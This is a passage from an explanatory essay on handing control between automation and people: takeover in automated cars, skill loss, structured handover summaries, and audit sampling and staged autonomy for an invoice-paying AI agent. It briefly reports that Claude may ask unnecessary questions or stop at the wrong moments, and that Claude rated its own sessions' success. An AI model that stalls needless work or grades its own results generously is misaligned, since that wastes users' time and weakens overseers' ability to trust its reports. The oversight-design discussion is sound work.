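| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
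| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show how consistent the direction was, not how large the differences were. In five of the nine experiments with a failure, people did worse after the failure when they had been using more automation. Three of the nine showed no clear relation.

The pattern was strongest in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The average correlation after a failure was −0.90 in this comparison, but only two of its six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure. The correlation is therefore weak evidence for a design rule that lets software interpret the situation but leaves the choice to a person.

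The students in Kaber and Endsley's study handled the most boxes when they chose the targets themselves and the computer only helped carry out their choices. Yet in Endsley's summary of research on the same ten levels of automation, people recovered most slowly from a failure when they could line up tasks for the computer in advance. They had made all the decisions, but some time before the failure. A developer who gives an AI agent ten tasks and goes to lunch may be in a similar position.

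The main dispute is about whether results from students apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Three of these four measured awareness, and none of the three found that it was related to the degree of automation. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect either.

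*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) reported an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Software helped the crews carry out procedures and automated more of the work in some conditions than in others. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure in this experiment was in a plant valve, not in the software, which operators could still use. They also objected that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew their current values. The study had eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect, and the operators' own ratings suggested that automation left them less involved. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and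 Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve matters most for handovers, because an operator takes over when the automation can no longer cope. The nuclear experiment therefore reveals little about takeovers. But the criticism of the earlier evidence is still valid, and Wickens and colleagues agree that the question is open for complex workplaces. A designer should expect automation to make novices worse at taking over, and should test whether the same is true of trained staff.

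### Which skills people lose

Some skills last longer than Bainbridge feared. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their instrument scanning and hand flying were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. A driver who steers well after a takeover might also be worse than before at anticipating what other traffic will do.

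Budzyń and colleagues (2025) raised the same concern about endoscopists. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The plausible range for the fall is about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

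Other explanations are harder to rule out because the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled after AI was introduced. Tired doctors might miss more growths even if they haven't come to rely on the software. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. The result is a good reason for hospitals to monitor unaided detection rates, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

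### Hands return before understanding

Understanding the surrounding traffic can take a driver several times as long as taking back control. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people video clips of motorway traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Errors in the number and position of cars stopped shrinking at around 7 to 12 seconds, but errors in speed were still shrinking at 20 seconds, by which time a car at 120 km/h has travelled 667 metres.

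Those participants only had to watch, while a driver also has to control the car. On the other hand, a driver can often brake safely without knowing the speed of every car nearby. The study therefore doesn't establish a minimum safe warning time, but it suggests that drivers who change lanes after a few seconds may be guessing how fast the traffic behind them is approaching.

Operators need time to regain stable control after a handover. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer stably after automated driving ended. What drivers do before the takeover also matters. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers of automated cars were less aware of the situation than manual drivers if they were busy with something other than driving.

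Drivers need spare capacity as well as awareness of the situation. Spare capacity is the difference between what a driver can manage and what the situation demands. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 simulated takeovers in which drivers had seven seconds to avoid a crash scene. Drivers with higher awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive reactions, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity. Some of the measures were drivers' own ratings, given after each takeover, so those who had just done well may have rated themselves more generously.

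If the finding holds, a detailed message on the windscreen could improve a driver's awareness while using up the capacity they need to steer. Slowing the car helps with both, because it gives the driver more time and makes the manoeuvre easier.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows that an operator can have control without understanding the situation. According to the final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors while the aircraft was cruising over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the two copilots announced almost at once that he had the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

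The false airspeed readings lasted about a minute at most. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned from his rest break about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The crew had the warning and an altimeter that showed them falling, but they never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing factors. A few more minutes might not have saved them, because the crew's first actions had made the situation harder to understand.

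### Earlier warnings and displays of uncertainty

A car can request a driver's attention before it requests a takeover. Lu and colleagues (2019) tested this with 41 drivers approaching pedestrian crossings in a simulator. In one condition, the car prompted drivers to watch the road 12 seconds before the crossing, then requested a takeover at seven seconds if pedestrians were crossing. In the other, it gave only the takeover request. With the earlier prompt, drivers took over faster and kept a larger safety margin, although the takeover request came at the same moment in both conditions.

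A system can use two thresholds, one for alerting the operator and a lower one for handing over control. A car might ask the driver to look up when its confidence drops below 95% and to take control when it drops below 80%. If the first request is unnecessary, the driver has been interrupted for only a few seconds. The upper threshold still can't be too high, because drivers will learn to ignore frequent, needless requests, just as users stop reading permission prompts.

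The car can also display its uncertainty continuously. Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 people use a simulated automated car in snow, and showed some of them the car's estimate of its ability to keep driving. Those who saw the display took control faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. The display seems to have helped them decide when to pay attention. This works only if the estimate falls before the car gets into trouble, because drivers may relax at the wrong time if it stays high until the last second.

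Slides hosted by NASA recommend displays that make the automation's behaviour visible (transparency) to reduce the problems that follow a failure. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from better displays, but it had too few experiments to rule one out.

A bare percentage helps mainly with the first level of awareness. A message such as "Snow is covering the lane markings" also helps the driver understand the problem and foresee that it will probably continue. Bainbridge recommended that automation alert people to unusual changes even while compensating for them. For example, an AI agent could report that a program passed its tests only on the thirtieth attempt, since the final result alone wouldn't show the difficulty.

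### Handover summaries

Hospitals have studied a handover method that also suits AI agents. When doctors change shifts, the incoming doctor takes responsibility for patients partway through treatment. The I-PASS programme gives the handover conversation a fixed structure: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of things to do, what might go wrong and how to respond, and a repetition of the main points by the incoming doctor.

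Starmer and colleagues (2014) evaluated the programme at nine hospitals with 10,740 patient admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The study compared periods before and after the hospitals introduced the programme, which also included training and observation with feedback, so the format alone may not explain all of the improvement.

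An agent can give a similar summary to the person who takes over its task. In this invented example, an agent has spent three hours moving customer records to a new database and then escalates:

| Part of the summary | Example | What it helps the person do |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 48,000 of 50,000 records copied; old database unchanged | See the current state |
| What was tried | Two retries of the other 2,000 failed because the new database rejects their date format | Understand the problem |
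| What is undecided | Convert the dates or leave them blank; billing starts at 18:00 and will skip missing customers | Foresee what each choice will lead to |

A shorter message, such as "Migration 96% complete, some errors remain", would leave the person to work out the rest from the agent's log. They might not find out about the billing run until customers' bills failed to arrive.

A summary can save enough time to change the escalation threshold. In the earlier examples, an $8 review covers about ten minutes of an accountant's time. If the accountant needs 20 minutes to understand a half-finished task, the review costs $16, and with a $200 loss and a perfect reviewer the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.92. A summary that cuts the reading time back to ten minutes makes tasks with confidence between 0.92 and 0.96 worth escalating.

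An agent that has misunderstood a task may repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. Ordinary software should therefore compile the facts it can, such as the commands that ran, the files that changed and the number of records copied. The agent's explanation can go next to these, with links to the evidence. It also makes sense to borrow the last step of I-PASS and have the person write down what they think the problem is before they see the agent's recommendation. This makes them work something out for themselves, and Endsley and Kiris's results suggest that people do less of this when a task is automated.

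No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people resume an agent's long task more successfully with a structured summary than with a log. The closest evidence concerns how well people understand work that AI helped them do. In a study published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete programming tasks with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

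The assistant answered questions in a chat rather than working alone for hours, and the developers were new to this library. People who let an agent do all the work would probably understand even less of it, but the experiment didn't test that. It does suggest that a developer who has to fix an agent's code may need an explanation of how the code works as well as of what went wrong.

A person who resumes an agent's task has an advantage over a driver because the agent can usually pause before its next step. It therefore matters less whether the warning comes ten seconds or ten minutes before the handover. The person can take as long to get a feel for the situation as Bainbridge's plant operators did. This holds only if other events can wait too. If the billing run starts at 18:00 and the agent escalates at 17:55, the person is in much the same position as the driver, and the safest fallback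 action is probably to postpone it.

### Scheduled manual work

Bainbridge suggested having operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't feasible. A simple simulator can teach how the process generally behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She did not test these proposals in a trial.

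The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that mixing aided and unaided work may not be enough to maintain skill. After the AI arrived, the centres still did roughly half of their examinations without it, and detection in those examinations fell. If reliance on AI was the cause, regular unaided work didn't prevent the decline. The doctors may have lacked feedback, since a doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback on the results. A hospital could therefore have doctors examine recorded colonoscopies without AI and then show them what they missed.

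Developers' practice should include the skills a takeover requires. Writing a new program by hand once a week maintains their coding skills but doesn't teach them to find a mistake in the middle of someone else's work. A team could save tasks its agent failed to finish, give them to developers with the agent switched off, and compare their diagnoses with the known cause. As an agent gets more reliable, real takeovers become too rare to provide this practice, so the team needs to schedule more of it.

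## Adapting the threshold to the person and the moment

Some people learn to take over better than others, and even a skilled operator is slower at the end of a night shift. A system can adapt its handovers to the person, but what it should change depends on whether people differ in skill, momentary readiness or preference:

| | Example | How fast it changes | What it should affect |
|---|---|---|---|
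| **Skill** | An accountant knows foreign tax law | Over weeks or months | The reviewer's error rate *h* in the cost formula, for each type of case |
| **Readiness** | A driver is drowsy or holding a phone | Within seconds or minutes | How much notice to give, or whether to wait |
| **Preference** | A user wants to approve every email | Whenever the user changes their mind | The choice between settings that are already safe |

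People can behave the same way for different reasons. An accountant who approves every invoice within five seconds may know the suppliers well, be exhausted or just dislike the task. The software should send more cases to an accountant who knows the suppliers, hold cases until morning for one who is exhausted and change nothing for one who dislikes the task, but it can't identify the reason from speed alone.

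### Predicting how ready a driver is

A car that sets the driver's notice by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time has to make that prediction while the driver is still reading or watching a film. The review by Liang and colleagues ranks the signals it could use by how well studies support them:

| What the car measures | Typical source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Road and traffic | Radar, lidar, satellite positioning | Wide |
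| State of the automation | System logs | Wide |
| Driver's physical readiness | Steering and pedal sensors | Wide |
| Driver's background and history | Questionnaires, past records | Moderate |
| Where the driver is looking | Cameras | Emerging |
| Driver's mental state | Wearable sensors, such as heart-rate trackers | Emerging |

The review is inconsistent about cameras, since its text calls visual attention a consistently validated signal, ready for use. It also distinguishes drowsiness, a strong urge to sleep, from fatigue, which can come from watching an empty motorway for an hour. A camera that detects drooping eyelids could miss a driver who is fatigued but wide awake.

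Combining several signals can work well in a simulator. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2020) used eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance, vehicle data and a questionnaire. Its model used the ten seconds before each takeover request to predict whether the driver would respond (96% accuracy), which of three bands the takeover time would fall into (93%), and which of three bands the takeover quality would fall into (83%). Earlier models had reached 61% to 79% on similar tasks. But a carmaker also needs to know how often the model mistakes a slow driver for a fast one. If only one takeover in ten were slow, a model that classified every driver as fast would be 90% accurate but would miss every slow driver.

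Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2021), in *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time*, tried to predict what a driver has understood. They used data from 32 people who watched 33 short clips of motorway traffic on a monitor and then rebuilt each scene by placing the cars. A model estimated their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, from eye movements alone. Its estimates correlated at 0.72 with the real scores, with a typical error of 0.121. A simple straight-line model had a correlation of only 0.36 but a similar typical error of 0.126. The straight-line model's results imply that guessing the average score every time would give an error of about 0.135, so the better model reduced that error by only about a tenth.

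Still, people who looked at the rear-view mirror more often tended to score higher, and those who looked at the road ahead more often tended to score lower, perhaps because they had less time for the mirrors. A camera that only checks whether the driver is facing forward would not detect this difference.

Body signals differ so much between people that a model trained on some drivers may fail on another. In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) had four men supervise a Level 2 Toyota on public highways. Each wore a wristband that recorded heart rate, skin conductance, temperature and movement. A model sorted 30-second stretches of the recordings into four levels of awareness. It was right 93% of the time when trained on the same driver, but only 54% when trained on the other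 three.

The 93% is probably too high. Each stretch began three seconds after the one before, so consecutive stretches shared 27 of their 30 seconds, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing. About nine out of ten test stretches would therefore have had an immediate neighbour in the training data. Each man also took part in only one intensive session, so the model may have learned to recognise parts of that drive. A fairer test would train on one day's drive and test on another day's. The drop to 54% is a real warning, although four drivers are too few to show how well a model trained on thousands would do.

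Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues suggest starting with a general model and gradually training a personal one. Until the personal model has enough data, the car should give a new driver as much notice as a slow driver would need. The same applies to a rental car, which may never collect enough data on any one driver.

Predicting how long a driver will need to take over can help even if the car can't see far enough ahead to give more notice. Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest warning the driver to pay less attention to their other task if the predicted time is longer than the notice the car could give. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) gives the example of a driver who would need eight seconds, and recommends that the car help them spot the hazards. The car could also slow down before anything goes wrong.

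### Shifting work when people are overloaded or bored

In a control room, software can respond to a person's state by taking over some of their work. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) tested this with people who supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles. Software that recognised targets helped one group all the time and another group only when a person's success at noticing changes on the display fell below a threshold. Both groups noticed more changes, were more aware of the situation and had a lower workload than people without the software. The group with occasional help noticed more changes and had a lower workload than the group with constant help.

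Wilson and Russell (2007) used brain activity and other body signals, rather than performance, to decide when to help people controlling simulated unmanned aircraft. A neural network estimated each person's mental workload from these signals and switched on help when the workload was high. People performed better with this help than with no help or with the same kind of help at random times. The random condition matters because help might improve performance whatever its timing. The gain was larger when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered help separately for each person.

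In these experiments, the rule helped people who were overloaded, but it can make things worse for a tired supervisor with too little to do. If the supervisor misses a warning and the software responds by handling more cases alone, the supervisor has less reason to follow the work. They can then miss the next warning too, which leads the software to take over still more.

Two older experiments suggest doing the opposite. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. The participants were poor at spotting automation failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards detected more failures than those whose engine task had stayed automated throughout. Freeman and colleagues (1999) used brain signals to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. People tracked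 better when the system responded to falling engagement by giving them the task back than when it responded by taking the task away.

If someone is falling asleep, the system shouldn't give work back to them. It should stop the car somewhere safe if they are driving, or find a replacement if they are supervising. So a system that adapts to low performance has to work out whether the person is overloaded, bored or unfit to continue. The number of cases they have handled in the last hour is a simple clue. If they miss warnings during a rush, the software can take over some of the work. If they miss them in a quiet hour, it can give them something to do or call a colleague.

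When an invoice reviewer is tired, the firm can delay the review instead of lowering the threshold. Suppose an accountant's error rate rises from 5% to 10% late in the day. If a review costs $8 and a mistake loses $200, the cost formula lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.86, so the software pays more invoices alone. But holding an invoice overnight costs only about $2 in lost discount, while the accountant's tiredness adds $10 in expected mistakes, so the firm should wait and keep the threshold at 0.91.

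### Learning what each person is good at

A firm can learn a person's skill from their results. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system that starts with no information about the person. For each case, the system chooses what support to give, such as no help, a prediction from an AI model or the consensus of experts. It then checks whether the person got the answer right and updates its estimate of what works for them on similar cases. It has to try options that don't yet look best, to test whether they are better. This kind of method is called a *contextual bandit*.

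In simulations, Bhatt and colleagues found that personal policies beat a single shared policy only for some patterns of expertise. Personalising helps when people need support on some cases and do better alone on others, but it adds little when one kind of support is best for a person on every case. The researchers also tested the method with real people on image and language questions, where the right answer is available at once. A firm may wait weeks to learn whether a payment was wrong, so its system would learn far more slowly.

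Personalising an escalation threshold is simpler, because only the reviewer's error rate has to change. The danger is overreacting to a few bad results. If a new accountant gets 4 of their first 20 checked invoices wrong, the raw error rate is 20% and the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.76. A better estimate combines their results with the team's:

$$\hat h=\frac{m\,h_0+e}{m+n}$$

Here *h*₀ is the team's error rate on one type of case, *e* is the number of errors the person made in *n* checked cases of that type, and *m* is the number of cases the team's rate counts for. With a team rate of 5% and *m* at 100, the new accountant's estimate is (5 + 4)/120, or 7.5%, and the threshold falls only to 0.885. After 30 errors in 200 cases, the estimate is 11.7% and the threshold is about 0.84. The value of *m* should be small if the firm's accountants differ a lot and large if they are similar.

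A lower threshold also gives a weak reviewer fewer cases, so they get less practice and less chance to show that they have improved. The firm can have them review old invoices with known answers, which takes some of their time but puts no money at risk.

### Preferences need a floor

Preferences are easy to collect, but people don't always want what they need. In a driving simulator, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, gave 57 people nine takeovers each with seven seconds' notice. Afterwards, the participants stated how much more or less time they would have liked. They generally wanted more, although nobody had crashed. A straight line fitted the answers well:

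$$\text{preferred notice}=6.14+0.86\times\text{takeover time}$$

A driver who took two seconds to respond wanted about 7.9 seconds to take over, and one who took four wanted about 9.6. A demanding memory task before the takeover brought drivers closer to a collision but didn't significantly change how much time they wanted, so their preferences can't replace a measure of their readiness.

The researchers turned the preferences into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The notice it gave was 13% closer to what drivers wanted than a fixed seven seconds was. However, a fixed notice of eight or nine seconds might have done as well, since most of the answers were above seven. The rule also gives some slower drivers less notice than faster ones. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds'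 notice, while one at 3.1 seconds gets 8.4. The straight line avoids this. None of the participants drove with either rule.

The car should give the driver's preferred notice or a safe minimum that the driver can't change, whichever is longer. Drivers could then have extra notice if the sensors can detect hazards far enough ahead, but they couldn't choose so little that they risked other people's lives. The simulator study suggests allowing at least one second for the evasive manoeuvre after the driver responds, but every takeover in it involved the same simulated lane change, which is too little evidence for a legal minimum.

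Software agents need the same limit. A user may let an agent reorganise their own photographs without asking, because the user bears the loss if it goes wrong. If the agent can email customers or delete a shared database, the organisation should set a minimum threshold for those actions, which users could raise but not lower.

### Trust or habit?

Some users of coding agents already adapt the handover themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. The share of sessions in which people let every action through automatically rose from the 20% mentioned earlier for new users to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

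Claude also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stops more often than people interrupt it. In a sample of stops, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

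Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a shift from checking each step to active monitoring. But both could rise without anyone becoming more watchful, because users who approve each action can refuse at the prompt and so rarely need to interrupt. Suppose all users, new and experienced, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve by hand and 21% when approval is automatic. The overall interruption rate is then 5% if 20% of turns are approved automatically, and 9% if 40% are. The 1% and 21% rates are invented, but they reproduce the published pattern exactly.

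Some evidence does point towards justified trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff may have stepped in less because the agent had become more reliable. But they are unusually expert users, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

Other figures fit poorly with the idea that people supervise most closely where it matters. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Checking every step of a long task is impractical, so the lower figure may reflect convenience more than trust. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people found the setting. It may also have risen because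 people who had bad experiences left before their 750th session.

Someone experienced with a tool can still be a beginner at the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, counts a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust as a beginner. Each instruction from people Claude rated as experts at the task led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices. After controls for the kind of work, its value and other differences, the number of actions per instruction rose by only 9% with each step on a five-point expertise scale, or about 41% from novice to expert. Sessions rated expert also succeeded more often. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

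To tell trust from habit, a firm can check whether people's approvals vary with risk. A user who approves 99% of requests to read a file and 70% of requests to delete one is distinguishing between the two. Someone who approves 97% of both probably isn't, especially if the rate stays the same after the agent has made a serious mistake. Until the firm has evidence that a user makes such distinctions, it shouldn't lower their threshold just because they have used the agent for a long time. Testers in the permission-prompt experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which is another reason for caution.

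### Stopping the setting from flipping

A setting that follows a noisy signal can switch back and forth every few seconds. Engineers prevent this with separate cut-offs for switching on and off, a technique called *hysteresis*. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C so that it doesn't switch constantly around 20°C.

Suppose a car estimates the driver's readiness every three seconds and gives longer notice when readiness is low. The driver's true readiness lies midway between the two settings, and the estimates scatter around it at random in a bell curve. The typical size of the scatter is one standard deviation:

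| Rule for switching | Average time between switches |
|---|---|
| One cut-off | 6 seconds |
| Two cut-offs, one standard deviation either side | 19 seconds |
| Two cut-offs, two standard deviations either side | 2 minutes 12 seconds |
| One standard deviation either side, three estimates in a row | 15 minutes |

The last row depends heavily on the estimates being independent, but the wristband estimates came from overlapping stretches, so three in a row would mostly repeat the same evidence. The car would have to wait 90 seconds for separate stretches.

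Stable settings also respond more slowly, which is more dangerous when the driver needs more notice than when they need less. The car should therefore lengthen the notice after a single low estimate of the driver's readiness, but it can wait for several minutes of good estimates before shortening it again. Once the car has sent a takeover request, it shouldn't shorten the notice at all, because the driver may already be relying on it.

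### What monitoring costs in privacy

Predicting readiness can require a lot of personal information. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* recommends systematically recording the driver's demographic details and using cameras or sensors inside and outside the car. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues kept their raw recordings private because they couldn't fully anonymise them without damaging the data. If a signal differs enough between people to need a personal model, it may also help to identify the person.

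The EU's General Safety Regulation (2019) requires drowsiness and distraction warning systems to work as a closed loop, delete data immediately after processing, and never make it available to third parties. This makes it hard to use the same recordings to train a personal model over several months. A carmaker might be able to update the model inside the car and discard the recordings, but it would need to establish that storing the model is lawful.

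Monitoring employees raises a further problem because they can't easily refuse. The EU's AI Act (2024) bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its recitals exclude physical states such as fatigue from the definition of emotion, so a firm may monitor whether a lorry driver is tired. The firm would have a much weaker case for using a wristband to detect whether an accountant is frustrated.

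Most firms can start with less intrusive signals. The three with the widest support in the review by Liang and colleagues come from the road, the automation and the controls, so a carmaker should add a camera or wristband only if it clearly improves predictions for drivers the model hasn't seen. For office reviewers, hours worked and accuracy on planted test cases are more direct measures than heart rate. If managers can see employees' tiredness scores, employees have a reason to hide their tiredness, and the system won't have the information needed to protect them.

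## Raising and lowering the threshold as evidence arrives

At a threshold of 0.96, the invoice agent pays 9,000 of the week's 10,000 invoices without human review, and about 70 of those payments are wrong. The accountants find errors among the 1,000 invoices in their queue, but nobody checks the other 9,000. Some mistakes surface when an unpaid supplier complains, though a supplier who is paid twice may not report it. If wrong payments rose from 70 to 200 a week, the accountants could see no change in their queue.

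The gap also distorts what the firm learns from the queue. Suppose accountants review 20 invoices with a confidence of 0.93 and find all 20 correct, which happens by luck 23% of the time. The firm decides that such invoices are safe and lets the agent pay them without review, so no later reviews correct its estimate. A run with unusually many errors does less lasting damage, because the firm keeps escalating those invoices and further reviews bring the estimate back up.

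Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study this trap in a system where a language model either answers a question or passes it to a busy expert. To avoid it, they start from a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, the lowest that fits the reviews so far. After 20 correct invoices out of 20, an ordinary 95% lower limit is 86%, so the firm would go on reviewing. The limit would reach 96% only after 74 correct invoices in a row. Their proposed algorithm is more cautious and, in a run of 100,000 decisions, would need 342. Pessimism can go too far, though, since a less cautious variant had lower costs in all six of their tests on real questions.

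They assume that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once a level has passed, their system may stop checking it and would then miss a later drop in accuracy.

### Audit samples

To find errors in cases the agent handles alone, the firm needs a person to check a random selection of them, called an audit sample. Auditing 5% of 9,000 payments means 450 checks a week. At $8 each, they cost $3,600, about a sixth of what the threshold saves.

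If the auditors find no errors in a week's 450 payments, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.67%, by the 3/*n* rule. But the agent's true rate is 0.78%, so the auditors will find an average of three or four errors a week. They have a 3% chance of finding none in a given week, and a 79% chance of at least one such week in a year. A firm that waits for a clean week before announcing a rate below 0.67% will therefore probably make that false announcement within a year. *Confidence sequences* avoid this problem. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) explains that they remain valid however often someone looks at the results and whenever the firm stops checking. However, they give a wider range than a single planned check would.

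Small audits are also slow to detect a decline. If the agent's error rate doubled, the auditors would expect to find seven errors a week instead of 3.5. An alarm set at eight errors a week would have only a 40% chance of catching the doubling in any given week, and would go off by chance about once in 37 weeks if the rate hadn't changed. An alarm set at 22 errors over four weeks would catch the doubling nearly 90% of the time, but the agent would have made about 280 extra wrong payments in those four weeks.

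The firm can sample some payments at a higher rate than others. A plain 5% sample contains about 400 payments with a confidence of 0.995 and only 50 with a confidence of 0.97, although the threshold depends mostly on the second group. If the auditors check 225 of each, the typical error in their estimate for the 0.97 group falls from 2.4 percentage points to 1.1. The typical error in their estimate of total errors rises only slightly, from 37 wrong payments a week to 39. The firm must then weight the results, because each error found in the 0.995 group represents about 36 wrong payments and each one in the 0.97 group about four.

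For an agent that works for hours, the auditors should sample whole tasks rather than single actions, since harm can build up over several steps that are each acceptable alone.

### Autonomy in three stages

With an audit sample in place, a firm can give an agent more freedom as the evidence improves. GitLab, a company that makes software-development tools, recommends three stages in its guidance on agents: the agent suggests, then acts with approval, then acts alone within limits while people handle the exceptions. It advises setting a target in advance for each step up, as a success rate over a stated number of cases. The guidance offers no data on how well this works, but it is easy to turn into a procedure. These invented conditions are for paying regular suppliers:

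| Stage | What happens | To enter | To drop back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | The agent proposes an answer and an accountant makes the payment | Every new class of action starts here | |
| Act with approval | The agent prepares the payment and an accountant approves or blocks it | At most 4 errors in 200 suggestions | 11 errors in 100 rechecked payments |
| Act alone with audits | The agent pays invoices above the threshold and auditors check 5% | At most 12 errors in 1,000 rechecked payments above the threshold | 8 errors in a week's 450 audits, or one loss over $5,000 |

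Meeting the entry conditions gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% for the second stage and below 2% for the third. The 2% limit is half the error rate at which a review pays for itself. An agent with a true error rate of 0.78% would pass the final test about 94% of the time. If the test required the same confidence in a rate below 1%, it would allow only four errors in the same 1,000 payments, and this agent would fail about 89% of the time.

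GitLab suggests tracking how often people accept the agent's output, but the acceptance rate is a poor entry condition on its own because it also rises when people approve without reading. In the first stage, accountants can enter their own answer before they see the agent's. In the second stage, a different accountant can recheck a sample of payments without knowing what the first accountant decided.

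Each class of action needs its own record. Under the thresholds in the earlier cost table, the agent needs 14 correct actions in a row to show that it can send supplier queries alone, 74 for payments to regular suppliers, and about 1,500 for payments to newly changed bank accounts. If only 20 suppliers change accounts each week, the last test takes 75 weeks, or longer if the agent makes an error, so it is sensible to leave those payments at the approval stage.

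GitLab also recommends that managers regularly ask why an agent that has met its target hasn't been given more autonomy. This works for supplier queries, where excess caution wastes money and mistakes do little harm. For changed accounts, asking that question at a monthly review gives the agent 12 chances a year to pass by luck.

### A formula that moves the threshold

Stages change a few times a year, but a threshold can change after every audited case. The best-known method comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They wanted prediction ranges that contain the true answer a set share of the time, even when the world changes in ways nobody has modelled. Their method widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. The equivalent for escalation is

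$$\text{new threshold}=\text{old threshold}+\eta\,(\text{error}-\alpha)$$

Here *error* is 1 if the audited case was wrong and 0 if it was right, *α* is the error rate the firm will accept, and *η* is the step size. With *α* at 0.01 and *η* at 0.05, one error raises the threshold by 0.0495. Each correct case lowers it by 0.0005, so the threshold ends up where it began if exactly one case in 100 is wrong.

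This step is far too large to apply directly to a confidence threshold of 0.96. One error would raise the threshold above 1, and the agent would escalate everything. The agent would then make no payments alone for the auditors to check, so the threshold would never come down. Gibbs and Candès adjust a percentile rather than a raw score. A firm can do the same by adjusting the share of invoices it escalates, starting with those the agent is least confident about. One error then raises the share from 10% to 14.95%. If the share reaches 100%, the firm has to count each escalated invoice as a case without an error, so that the share starts falling again.

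Even on this scale, a step of 0.05 makes the share unstable. The number of errors in 450 audits typically varies by about two from week to week by chance, which would move the share by ten percentage points. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments, which would reduce that movement to one point.

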